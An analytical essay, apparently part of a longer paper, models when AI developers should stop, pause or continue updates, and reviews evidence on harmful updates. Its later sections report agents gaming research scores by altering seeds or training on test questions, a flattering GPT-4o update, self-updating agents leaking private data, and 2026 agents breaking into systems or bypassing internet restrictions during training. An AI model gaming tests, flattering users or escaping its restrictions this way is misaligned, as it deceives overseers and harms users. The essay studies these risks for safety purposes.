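| Beta(20, 980) | 52 | 64% | 18.7 |
| Beta(2, 98) | 98 | 75% | 24.6 |
| Beta(1.5, 73.5) | 147 | 81% | 28.4 |
| Beta(1, 49) | no limit | approaches 100% | approaches 49 |

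The less the developer knows, the longer it should continue and the more cumulative risk it should accept. This conclusion is uncomfortable because people often treat uncertainty about a danger as a reason to hold back. It holds because the developer can stop later if the estimate has not fallen enough, and loses only V if ruin occurs. If H is 30, a developer with the Beta(2, 98) prior stops after 38 updates, compared with 19 for a developer that knows p. If H is 49 or more, neither should start. The chance to learn does not give the uncertain developer more reason to start, because the only bad news it can receive is ruin.

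### Why a uniform prior never says stop

Someone who claims to know nothing about p might treat every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Under this uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the first update has a 50 percent chance of ruin. After n clean updates, the estimated chance that the next one causes ruin is 1/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession.

When V = n, the expected gain from another update is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the expected loss is n/(n + 2). The gain exceeds the loss by 1/(n + 2), which shrinks as n grows but stays positive, so another update always looks worthwhile.

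A plan for n updates succeeds with probability 1/(n + 1) and has an expected value of n/(n + 1). As n rises from 1 to 9 to 99, the expected value rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, while the chance of survival falls from 50 to 10 to 1 percent. As with proportional gains, a longer plan always has a slightly higher expected value, so no plan is best. Here the gains are constant, and there is no best plan entirely because the developer's beliefs become more favourable exactly fast enough to keep pace with V.

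This balance is fragile. If each attempt reduces the payoff by 0.01, the developer stops after 98 updates. If gains start at 10 and each later gain is 90 percent of the one before, the developer stops after four. If H is slightly more than a single gain, the developer should not make the first update. A developer whose model implies that it should continue forever should therefore check whether it has left out a downside or chosen its prior for convenience.

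### Do weaker systems tell us about stronger ones?

A run of clean updates lowers the estimated probability of harm under the Beta model but raises it under the threshold model. If both developers apply the rules of probability correctly, then after 49 clean updates the one with the Beta(2, 98) prior will have lowered its estimate of p from 2 to 1.3 percent, and the one that expected a threshold somewhere in the first 100 steps will have raised its estimate from 1 to 2 percent.

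The Beta and threshold models differ in how they assume the updates are related. In the Beta model, each update carries the same fixed risk, like another toss of the same coin. In the threshold model, each update moves the system to a new state, and past success shows only that the earlier states were safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses the term *step hazard* for the danger of advancing to a stronger model. This fits the threshold model better, since the paper defines step hazard as the danger of training a model whose properties nobody yet knows.

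The same engineers, tests and release procedures often handle successive models, so a long clean record with weaker systems is evidence that the process is sound. It also counts against the view that all updates of this kind are dangerous. But a system that cannot cause a certain harm will have a clean record for that harm whatever its inclinations. A hundred models that could not have evaded human supervision provide almost no evidence about whether the first model able to evade it will do so.

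A rough compromise is to count each clean result on a weaker system as a fraction of a full trial. With the Beta(2, 98) prior, the stopping point is 98 updates if each clean result counts in full, 66 if it counts as half and 49 if it doesn't count at all. Choosing the fraction requires an argument about what causes the harm and whether the weaker systems were capable of it, because the record doesn't show which fraction is right.

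I would not expect one fraction to suit every update.

A refresh that keeps a model at its current level resembles the updates before it, so its fraction should be close to one. The fraction should be much lower for an update that gives the system a new kind of ability, such as acting for days without supervision.

### When harm is survivable and informative

If the developer survives a harmful update, it can learn from failures as well as successes. Keller and Rady (2015) model this situation in *Breakdowns*. Their example is the lithium-ion battery in aircraft, which is lighter than the older nickel–cadmium type. After the new batteries were suspected of causing fires in a series of incidents on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350.

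In the model, a user chooses between a safe technology with a known running cost and a risky one that is either good or bad. In the simplest version, only a bad one breaks down, at random times and at a certain average rate. Each month without a breakdown makes the user more confident that the risky technology is good. A single breakdown proves that it is bad, and the user switches permanently to the safe one.

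Let s be the yearly cost of the safe technology, L the average cost of a breakdown, m the yearly rate of breakdowns if the technology is bad, and i the yearly discount rate. If the technology is bad, the user will eventually pay L once and then s every year. Spread over time, that is a yearly cost of iL + s, which the user discounts by m/(i + m) because it begins only with the first breakdown. If the technology is good, the cost is zero. Trying it is therefore worthwhile if the probability that it is bad is below

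(i + m)s / (m(iL + s)).

Suppose s is 1 a year, L is 10, a bad technology breaks down once every two years on average, and the discount rate is 5 percent. The user should try the technology as long as the probability that it is bad is below 73 percent. A user who considered only immediate costs would compare s with the expected cost of a bad technology, which is 5 a year, and would try the technology only if the probability that it is bad were below 20 percent.

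The gap between 20 and 73 percent comes from being able to switch back. A user who had to commit to the risky technology forever would also have a limit of 20 percent. Larger harms lower both limits but leave a wide gap. If L is 100, the limits are 2 and 18 percent.

Each success also moves the user further from stopping, whereas it moves the burglar closer, and only a breakdown ends the user's experiment. If harm is recoverable, a developer should thus pay most attention to its failures, but if harm would mean ruin, it has to stop while everything is still going well.

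In practice a good technology also fails occasionally, so one breakdown doesn't prove that a technology is bad. Suppose a bad technology fails every two years on average and a good one every 20 years. A user who starts with a 5 percent probability that the technology is bad would raise it to 34 percent after one breakdown. It would take about five years without another breakdown for the probability to fall back to 5 percent. Whether to continue after the first breakdown depends on the costs. Keller and Rady show that the best policy is still to stop when the probability rises above a single cutoff, though there is no simple formula for the cutoff.

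### Should adoption wait for more information?

Society faces a similar problem when it decides how quickly to adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman, and separately Gans, assume that society becomes more confident as time passes without evidence of harm. They give different advice about speed because they make different assumptions about where that evidence comes from.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, information about the risk of disaster comes with time, regardless of how many sectors of the economy use the technology. Their numerical example starts with a 20 percent probability that a disaster will occur at some point, after an average wait of 20 years. If no disaster has occurred after 20 years, the probability falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Society can therefore learn about the risk safely by waiting, while adopting early exposes sectors that may be unable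 to switch back.

The best adoption path starts slowly and then speeds up. In the example, half of the sectors using the technology could not abandon it after a disaster, and yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's gross output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

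By the paper's formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, because it pulls ahead of the old technology sooner. The most exposed sectors should wait longer for the faster technology than for the slower one, because its possible damage is also greater. Caution explains only part of the initial delay in both cases. The example also assumes that the old and new technologies start out equally productive, so switching brings no gain at first.

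Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harm is discovered only through use. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. If no one has adopted it, the regulator learns nothing by waiting.

The table shows how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption, compared with adoption if no learning were possible. A regulator is optimistic if it would adopt AI even without the prospect of learning more.

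| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | faster | slower for an optimist, faster or unchanged for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | unchanged | slower for an optimist, unchanged for a pessimist |

Partial adoption can be best when use brings information but is irreversible. In the earlier two-period example, where the possible damage is ten times the benefit, the best first-period rate at a 10 percent probability of harm is one half. That exposes half of the economy to permanent damage in return for a 50 percent chance of discovering a real danger before the rest adopts. Partial adoption stops being worthwhile at about 12 percent. (These figures too come from the model's payoffs, because the draft's formula for partial adoption does not match them.)

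So the disagreement is largely about facts, and the answer may depend on the type of harm. Testing before release can reveal whether a model will help with a cyberattack. It is less suited to harms that depend on how people respond. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless at first but changes behaviour once many people use it. OpenAI recognised that its GPT-4o update was too flattering only after release, which supports his view for this kind of harm. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that society might learn something from early adoption in a few sectors, but leave the question to future work.

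Learning from an update's effects does not justify risking ruin, because a ruinous update leaves no later decisions to improve. The case for faster adoption is strongest when any harm would be limited, visible and reversible. It is weakest when an update could be ruinous, which is also when a developer would most like to know p, the probability that the next update is harmful.

### How much a clean record can prove

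If n comparable trials produce no failures, there is a simple upper limit on p. The probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability is only 5 percent, since any higher p would make the record even more surprising. For large n, this gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. After 100 clean trials the bound is about 3 percent, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3 percent.

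The developer can compare the bound with the break-even probability, which is g/(V + H + g) when attempts are free. If V + H is 1,000 times g, an update is worth making only if p is below about 0.1 percent, and showing this with 95 percent confidence takes roughly 3,000 trials without a failure. If V + H is a million times g, it takes about 3 million. A single failure among the trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so when V + H is 1,000 times g, the developer needs about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

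An expected-value calculation uses the average estimate of p rather than an upper bound, so it requires fewer clean trials. With a uniform prior, about 1,000 clean trials would bring the average estimate down to 0.1 percent. It would take about 2,000 more to be fairly sure that p is no higher than that.

A developer cannot obtain this evidence from the series it is assessing. With equal gains and H at zero, a developer that has made n successful updates breaks even on the next one if p is 1/(n + 1), while the upper bound from its record is about 3/n. After 49 successes, the break-even probability is 2 percent and the bound is about 6 percent. Further successes lower both, but the bound stays about three times the break-even probability, so a developer that requires the bound to be below break-even would never make another update. The average estimate from a uniform prior, 1/(n + 2), is always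 just below break-even, so a developer that relies on this estimate would always make another update.

Running 3,000 real updates to show that p is below 0.1 percent would also defeat the purpose, because if p were 0.1 percent, the chance of ruin along the way would be 95 percent. The trials have to take place where failure is harmless, for example in simulations or with restricted copies of the system, but then they may not be comparable to real updates. A model may behave differently when it has real access and real users, and 3,000 variations on one test may amount to far fewer independent trials. The bound accounts only for chance variation, so it can be wrong if the tests leave out the dangerous situation.

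### What an error in p costs

With constant gains, the stopping point is close to g/p, so a developer that estimates p at half its true value makes about twice as many updates as it should. The table shows the results when the true value of p is 2 percent and H is zero.

| Believed p | Updates made | True cumulative risk | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 98% | 3.6 |
| 1% | 99 | 86% | 13.4 |
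| 2% | 49 | 63% | 18.2 |
| 4% | 24 | 38% | 14.8 |
| 8% | 12 | 22% | 9.4 |

A developer loses more expected value by underestimating p than by overestimating it by the same factor. The difference is small for a factor of two but large for a factor of four, where underestimating p loses 80 percent of the possible expected value and overestimating it loses about half.

Harm beyond V increases the asymmetry. If H is 30 and p is actually 2 percent, the best number of updates is 19, with an expected value of 3.4. A developer that believes p is 4 percent never starts and so forgoes the 3.4. A developer that believes p is 1 percent makes 69 updates, with an expected value of −5.4.

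## What is known about harmful updates in AI development

Evidence about real updates comes from laboratory experiments, the logs of automated research and companies' accounts of their own mistakes. It shows fairly well how gains shrink and how often an attempt fails. There is much less evidence about p, and nearly all the harm on record is harm a developer can undo.

### Training too hard against an imperfect measure

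People can't judge every answer a language model produces in training, so developers often train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. At first the answers improve. With enough training, the language model learns to produce answers that score well for reasons people don't care about, and quality falls while the score keeps rising.

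Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of the labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and used the large one to measure true quality.

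They compared two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to each question and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, true quality depended on how far the answers had moved from what the original model would have written. Let d be that distance (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), and let R be the gain in true quality. The curves that fitted best were

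R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means the gains run out sooner.

For best-of-n sampling, the marginal effect of distance on quality is α − 2βd. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the marginal effect is α − β − β log d. Quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

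The table shows the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration.

| Answers per question (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in true quality | Marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.22 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | −0.58 |

Twenty answers bring 92 percent of the possible gain, with about a seventh of the computation needed to reach the peak. The developer should stop at the peak only if optimisation uses no resources. If each unit of distance uses resources worth c, the developer should stop earlier, at d = (α − c)/(2β).

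Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data led to better results. A larger language model gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, affected true quality in the same way as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

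Some later methods train models directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length, a simple feature that models learn to exploit, did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

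In the update model, these curves describe g. Each further stretch of training adds less than the one before, and eventually the gain turns negative. The loss L from training slightly too long is small, because the developer can return to a saved earlier version. Gao and colleagues could measure true quality at every point, but a developer usually has only the reward model's score and a limited number of human judgments, which makes the peak hard to locate. The curves also describe average quality, so they provide no information about H, and a model at its peak could still have learned a rare and dangerous behavior.

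### How many attempts a research loop keeps

Keep-or-revert loops provide counts of successful and failed changes. In such a loop, an AI agent makes a change, tests the result and keeps the change only if a score improves. The best-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. In autoresearch, the agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for a fixed time, typically five minutes, and checks how well the model predicts text that was not in its training data.

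*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch lets you run hundreds of AI* gives about the same figures, and both accounts rely on Karpathy's own posts on X. Together, the 20 changes cut the time to train a larger model to GPT-2's level by 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

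That is a success rate of about 3 percent, but other counts are higher. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reports that 29 of 276 changes, or 11 percent, were kept on more powerful hardware. Those 276 experiments may be an early part of the run that reached 700. If so, the figure of 20 must be a stricter count, perhaps of changes that still helped on a larger model. VentureBeat also mentions a user whose overnight run on a small home computer produced seven successes in 35 experiments.

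None of these rates is an estimate of p. The agent's roughly 680 unsuccessful changes to Karpathy's code included some that made the model worse and probably many that made no difference, but the loop discarded them, losing only a little computing time. They are therefore evidence about c. If 3 percent of attempts succeed and failures do no damage, another attempt is worthwhile as long as c is less than 3 percent of the gain from a success.

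To estimate p, we need to know whether any of the changes that passed were harmful. Some may have passed by luck, as in the *PACE* experiments. If a useless change had a 1 percent chance of passing, about seven would have passed in Karpathy's run. The speed-up on a larger model is good evidence that most of the 20 were real improvements, although a few could have contributed nothing to the combined gain of 11 percent.

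*Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) checked this more carefully for a financial research agent already in use. Its loop proposed one change at a time and reran 18 questions once. When aiming for accuracy, it kept a change if the pass rate rose by at least one point and the cost by no more than 50 percent. With 18 questions, each extra correct answer adds 5.6 points, so one lucky answer could be enough to meet the accuracy requirement. The researchers then compared the final versions with the original on separate questions, running each version three times, and judged the results by a rule written beforehand. A change aimed at cutting costs had an effect larger than the normal variation between runs, but one aimed at accuracy did not. The paper describes the loop's test as a way to filter changes, not as proof that they work.

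A developer that overestimates its gains can stop at the wrong time. If every update adds the same gain g and ruin would destroy nothing outside the project (H = 0), the size of g doesn't affect the number of updates. It does when H is above zero. With p at 2 percent and H at 30, a developer that believed each update added 2 when it really added 1 would stop after 34 updates instead of 19.

Besides luck, the score can rise because agents game the test. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) reports that agents in loops with a single score have changed the random starting conditions or narrowed the test data to get a better result. The paper's system keeps a permanent record of each experiment's predicted and actual results, and it bars most of its agents from deciding the direction of the research. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a personal essay, describes a benchmark in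 which agents had to train a language model by themselves. Some trained it on the test questions, and others submitted a model that someone else had already tuned. In these cases the loop accepts changes it should reject, so its s, the share of harmful updates that testing catches, is lower than it looks.

Longer runs give some idea of how gains shrink. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent that redesigned an image-recognition network over about ten weeks and roughly 100 experiments. A single early change produced about 80 percent of the total accuracy gain on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Dozens of experiments with little progress followed.

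A developer that assumed gains could only shrink would have stopped there, but progress then picked up again. The recovery coincided with giving the agent access to research papers, though other parts of the set-up changed at the same time. This is a real example of the problem with looking only one step ahead, since an investment with no immediate gain made later experiments more productive. The keep-or-revert rule has the same weakness, because it discards any change that makes results worse at first but better later. The researchers ended the project after a later plateau, partly because they wanted to finish their analysis. With only one run, they could not tell how typical this pattern is.

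### Agents that become less safe as they improve

Choosing updates only by task performance can let through a change that makes an AI system more dangerous. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested this with agents that learn from their own experience. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of programming problems in three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without these notes, using the same underlying language model. The agent refused 99.4 percent of the requests without the notes and 54.4 percent with them. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

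In another experiment from the same study, language models wrote their own training problems and learned from solving them. Safety tests every ten steps showed a gradual decline in the share of safe responses over 200 training steps. Because the harm accumulated across many steps, it is hard to describe with a single p for each update.

A test that compares each version only with the one before can miss a gradual decline. If every update lowers safety by one percentage point and the test allows a drop of two, all of them pass, and after 45 updates the system has lost 45 points. A comparison with the original version would catch this. The loop in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* includes such a check when the goal is to cut costs. It rejects a change if the pass rate falls more than ten points below that of the session's first run.

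*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants that update their own instructions, memory or tools. The researchers wrote 48 sequences of tasks involving a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and other records. In each sequence, the agent first worked on five ordinary tasks and could change itself in response to feedback. The researchers then prevented further changes and gave it five tasks that tested whether it would, for example, share private information or act without permission. A second agent that had never changed itself took the same tests.

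Across three language models, the agents that had updated themselves completed 47 percent of the test tasks, compared with 36 percent for the unchanged agents. But they also failed 316 of the 720 safety tests, or 44 percent, while the unchanged agents failed none. One agent had written a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked, when it should have hidden them by default.

The researchers used an automated search to find tasks where an updated agent would fail and an unchanged one would not. The 44 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often self-updates cause harm in normal use, and the zero for unchanged agents is largely a result of the selection. Across all the tasks the search tried, updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32 percent) and unchanged agents failed 833 times (24 percent). This eight-point difference is probably a better guide to the effect of the updates,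 though even this larger set comes from a search for failures. In 242 of the cases, only the unchanged agent failed, so some updates may have made the agents safer.

Das and colleagues also tested a monitor that read the written reasoning of one of the three models to identify responses that would break a safety rule. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. If a test of whole updates had the same rates (s = 71 percent, f = 10 percent), it would move the stopping point in the running example from 49 to about 152. The monitor caught only 55 percent of harmful responses when the agent had changed its tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

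Both studies show that an update can raise V on the measure a developer watches while causing a loss on a measure the developer doesn't watch. Their estimates apply to L, since the developer can delete a bad note or restore an old tool. The tests used controlled environments with invented users, so they measure how often an agent would do something unsafe but not how much damage would follow. They also can't show how a developer's full set of safeguards would perform.

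### An update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a rare case where a developer has described a harmful update, its testing and the recovery in some detail. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for excessive flattery. It released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

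The cause resembles the problem that Gao and colleagues measured. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their approval, like a reward model's score, is an imperfect measure of quality.

The quick rollback limited L for OpenAI, but the company did not quantify the harm to users. Restoring the earlier model could not undo what a person had already done on bad advice.

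The case is also a weak basis for estimating p. If the withdrawn version was one of the five major GPT-4o updates that OpenAI counted, the observed rate is one in five, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 72 percent. That rate includes only harm serious enough for OpenAI to withdraw the update, so it excludes any less obvious harm from the other four.

### What developers decided in 2026

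In 2026, several developers interrupted training as well as releases. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy, after agents in one of its security tests had broken into another company's systems. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

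OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. The company stopped all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It planned to resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents from the summer, so the exact trigger is uncertain.

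These decisions resemble the update model in one respect. The developers held back from further updates when they had reason to raise their estimate of p, but none of them ended the series. They treated p as something they could lower with more work, and a pause gives them time to do that while keeping V.

They also show that a developer faces risk before it has a finished model to test. If a tenth of the ruinous risk in the earlier testing example arose during training, where tests before release can't help, the stopping point would fall from 392 to about 206.

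OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after worrying test results is easier to compare with the stopping rule. The company already had a working model, so V was secure. The improvement the new version would have brought was g. By keeping the old model, OpenAI lost what it had spent developing the new one and gave up g at least until it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI never released the model, so nobody knows what it would have done with real users, and nobody can tell whether the tests caught a harmful update or wrongly rejected a good one. The same problem arises whenever a developer blocks an update, so a developer finds it much harder to estimate s and f from its own decisions than from an experiment where it knows which updates are bad.

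The decisions don't reveal what value of p the developers had in mind either. A company might pause because it fears a catastrophe, or because it expects lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. All of these raise the marginal cost of an update, but only some of them harm other people.

### Why the record gives no rate of ruin

These cases can't be combined into a general estimate of p, because an update is a very different thing in each. An attempt in Karpathy's loop is a small edit to a training script, an update in the assistant experiments is a change to a file, and GPT-4o's update went to everyone using ChatGPT. Seven hundred harmless edits to a small model would give an upper bound on p of about 0.4 percent under the 3/n rule, but that bound would not apply to a system capable of causing a disaster, because the small model could not have caused one.

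Counting only major releases leaves too few cases to estimate p well. OpenAI's GPT-6 releases on six dates in autumn 2026 were not ruinous, but six clean results are compatible with a p as high as 39 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Few people would believe that p is near that high, though their reasons come from other knowledge about the models.

Published cases are also a selected sample. Researchers look for tasks on which agents fail, and companies write long explanations when something has gone badly wrong, so harmful updates are likely to be over-represented. But developers have little reason to publish faults they fix before release, and they may never notice some harm. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

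Ruinous harm would be missing from the published record, because only survivors can publish, and if H included most of humanity, hardly anyone would be left. The absence of such a case is some evidence against a very high p, but we can't use it to tell whether p is one in a thousand or one in a million.

### Safety cases before training

Since past results can't establish that p is low enough, a developer has to argue for it another way. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where failures can be deadly. In the update model, the developer would have to show that p is below the break-even probability, (g − c)/(V + H + g), and explain how it estimated p and H.

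*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development. Company procedures have tended to focus on later stages. For example, the risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might get around human oversight.

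OpenAI has since proposed that safety cases should come before further frontier training. The developer would then decide while it can still avoid most of c and all of the risk that arises during the run. But the model would not exist yet, so nobody could test it. The safety case would have to rely on experience with weaker models, which may be a poor guide to a stronger one, and on limits that hold however the model behaves, such as restrictions on what it can access.

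Limits of this kind mainly reduce the damage from a harmful update and may not change its probability, but reducing the damage can be enough to justify an attempt. If V is 10, g is 1 and attempts are free, reducing H from 1,000 to 30 raises the break-even probability from about 0.1 to 2.4 percent. A developer needs far less evidence to defend an estimate of 2.4 percent than one of 0.1 percent.

A safety case also has to cover the time it takes to notice a problem and respond. In the September incident, the run continued for more than two hours after the first alert. For a similar run, OpenAI would need to explain what an agent could do in that time and why the damage would be recoverable.

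## Pausing instead of stopping

The stopping rule compares making the next update now with never making it. Usually the developer can also keep the current model until safety research has lowered p, and then make the update. Such a pause, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, can be better than both going ahead and stopping for good.

### The value of waiting

A successful update is better than a ruinous one by W = V + H + g, because with success the developer keeps V, other people keep H, and the update adds g. Suppose a month of safety research would lower p to p′, delaying the improvement by a month would lose D in value, and an equally ruinous disaster has probability b of happening during that month.

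Measured from the level that ruin would leave, making the update now has an expected value of (1 − p)W. Waiting a month and then making it has an expected value of (1 − b)(1 − p′)W − D. Waiting is better when

(p − p′)W > D + b(1 − p′)W.

The left side is the fall in p multiplied by the value of getting through the update safely. The right side is the value lost to delay plus the risk incurred while waiting.

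In the running example, a developer with V at 49 and p at 2 percent is exactly at its stopping point, and W is 50. Suppose each month of research removes a tenth of the remaining p, a month's delay reduces value by 0.02, and b is 0.05 percent. The first month of research gains 0.10 and loses about 0.045, so the developer should wait. Each later month reduces p by less, and after eight months in total, another month would lose more than it gains. By then p is 0.86 percent, and an update that only broke even before the pause is worth at least 0.57 more than keeping the current model.

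Under this rule, a pause is worthwhile only if something that happens during it lowers p. If nobody does useful safety research, p′ equals p and waiting has only downsides. Also, b should include only dangers that the update would end or shorten, because a risk that would continue at the same rate afterward is no reason to hurry.

When H is very large and delay loses little, D hardly matters and W nearly cancels out. The developer should then keep waiting while each month of research lowers p by more than the risk of disaster during that month.

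### Step hazard and state hazard

Whether a slower pace is safer depends on the source of the danger. *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, and it depends on how far development goes. *State hazard* is the danger of having a system at a given level of capability in use, and it builds up every month the system stays at that level.

Suppose development has ten steps left, each step carries a hazard of 1 percent, and each month of use carries 0.1 percent. A developer that spends one month at each level accumulates a hazard of 10 percent from the steps and 1 percent from use, or 11 percent in total. If it spends six months at each level, the hazard from use rises to 6 percent and the total to 16 percent. The probability of catastrophe rises from 10.4 to 14.8 percent. Even if the extra time let researchers halve the hazard of every step, the total hazard would only return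 to 11 percent.

There is no step hazard during a complete pause, but the same steps remain when development resumes. Only a permanent stop avoids them, and the state hazard continues even then.

### When standing still is not safe

The stopping rule treats V as safe once the developer stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question the same assumption for civilisation. If existing technology already carries a constant risk of ending civilisation, catastrophe is certain in the long run under permanent stagnation. With a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37 percent, and the chance for 5,000 years is under 1 percent.

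Long-term survival is possible only if the yearly risk eventually falls toward zero fast enough for its sum over all years to stay finite. If it does, and if the risk depends only on the level of technology, advancing faster along the same path reduces the total risk because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so growth can lead them to control the risk sooner. In their example, a modest acceleration has a small effect. With the risk at 0.1 percent a year and a 65 percent chance of long-term survival, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

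Faster progress can raise the risk if protection does not speed up with it. In one of their examples, the danger from technology grows as a power of time, while protective measures follow a fixed timetable and divide the danger by the square of time. The chance of long-term survival is about 14 percent if the danger grows as time to the power 0.5, but zero if an acceleration raises that power to 1.5. A developer that speeds up only capability research is closer to this case than to a balanced acceleration of all technology.

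The result can also reverse when the risk comes from the steps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard vary with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. When ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the monthly hazard and halves the number of months, so the total risk stays the same. When ζ is 2, the monthly hazard quadruples and the total risk doubles. When ζ is below 1, faster progress is safer. These results assume that policy stays fixed. If society is already giving up consumption for safety, and doing so optimally, a brief acceleration adds risk only once ζ is somewhat above 1. When all the risk comes from steps, a permanent stop is the safest choice.

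*Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a newer version of the work, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, takes the work to mean that slowing down usually raises total risk. That doesn't follow from a positive safest rate, because the current rate could already be above it.

In the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter objected to an earlier form of the argument, saying that speeding through a dangerous period probably stops making sense if the peak risk is high enough. If the risk depends only on the level of technology, a higher peak makes it more important to pass quickly, provided that civilisation is going to pass it at all. The objection is stronger when the alternative is to stop before the peak. If civilisation stopped at a constant risk of 0.01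 percent a year, it would last 10,000 years on average. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries could reasonably prefer that to a peak that is likely to be fatal, but someone who cares only about surviving indefinitely could not.

### Choosing when to deploy

If one update would end the background danger, the developer has to choose when to deploy it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a minimal model of this choice that Damon Binder published in 2021. In the model, the update is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Deploying it might cause extinction, but if deployment goes well, the superintelligence protects humanity from other threats, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

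Let q be the probability that deployment causes extinction, and let b now be the yearly probability of extinction from other causes. Humanity survives if it reaches the deployment date and the deployment succeeds. The best date to deploy is when the chance of success, 1 − q, is growing at a proportional rate of b per year. Before then, another year of research raises the chance of survival by more than the background danger lowers it.

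If q shrinks at a constant yearly rate k, this happens when

q = b/(b + k).

Suppose research cuts q by 10 percent a year and b is 0.1 percent. Humanity should then wait until q falls to about 1 percent, which takes 29 years if q starts at 20 percent.

A decision-maker facing more background danger would accept more risk. With b at 1 percent, the limit rises to almost 9 percent and the wait falls to about 8 years. A government that fears destruction in a war might set b this high based on the threat to its own survival, even though the risk to humanity is much lower. A new safety technique that lowered q from 12 to 5 percent could then backfire, because the government would deploy immediately, at five times the risk that would be best for humanity.

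### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom instead counts only the survival of people who are alive now. For them, the background danger is ordinary death, and about 170,000 people die each day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding when to have a risky operation. The patient might get a better surgeon by waiting, but could die first.

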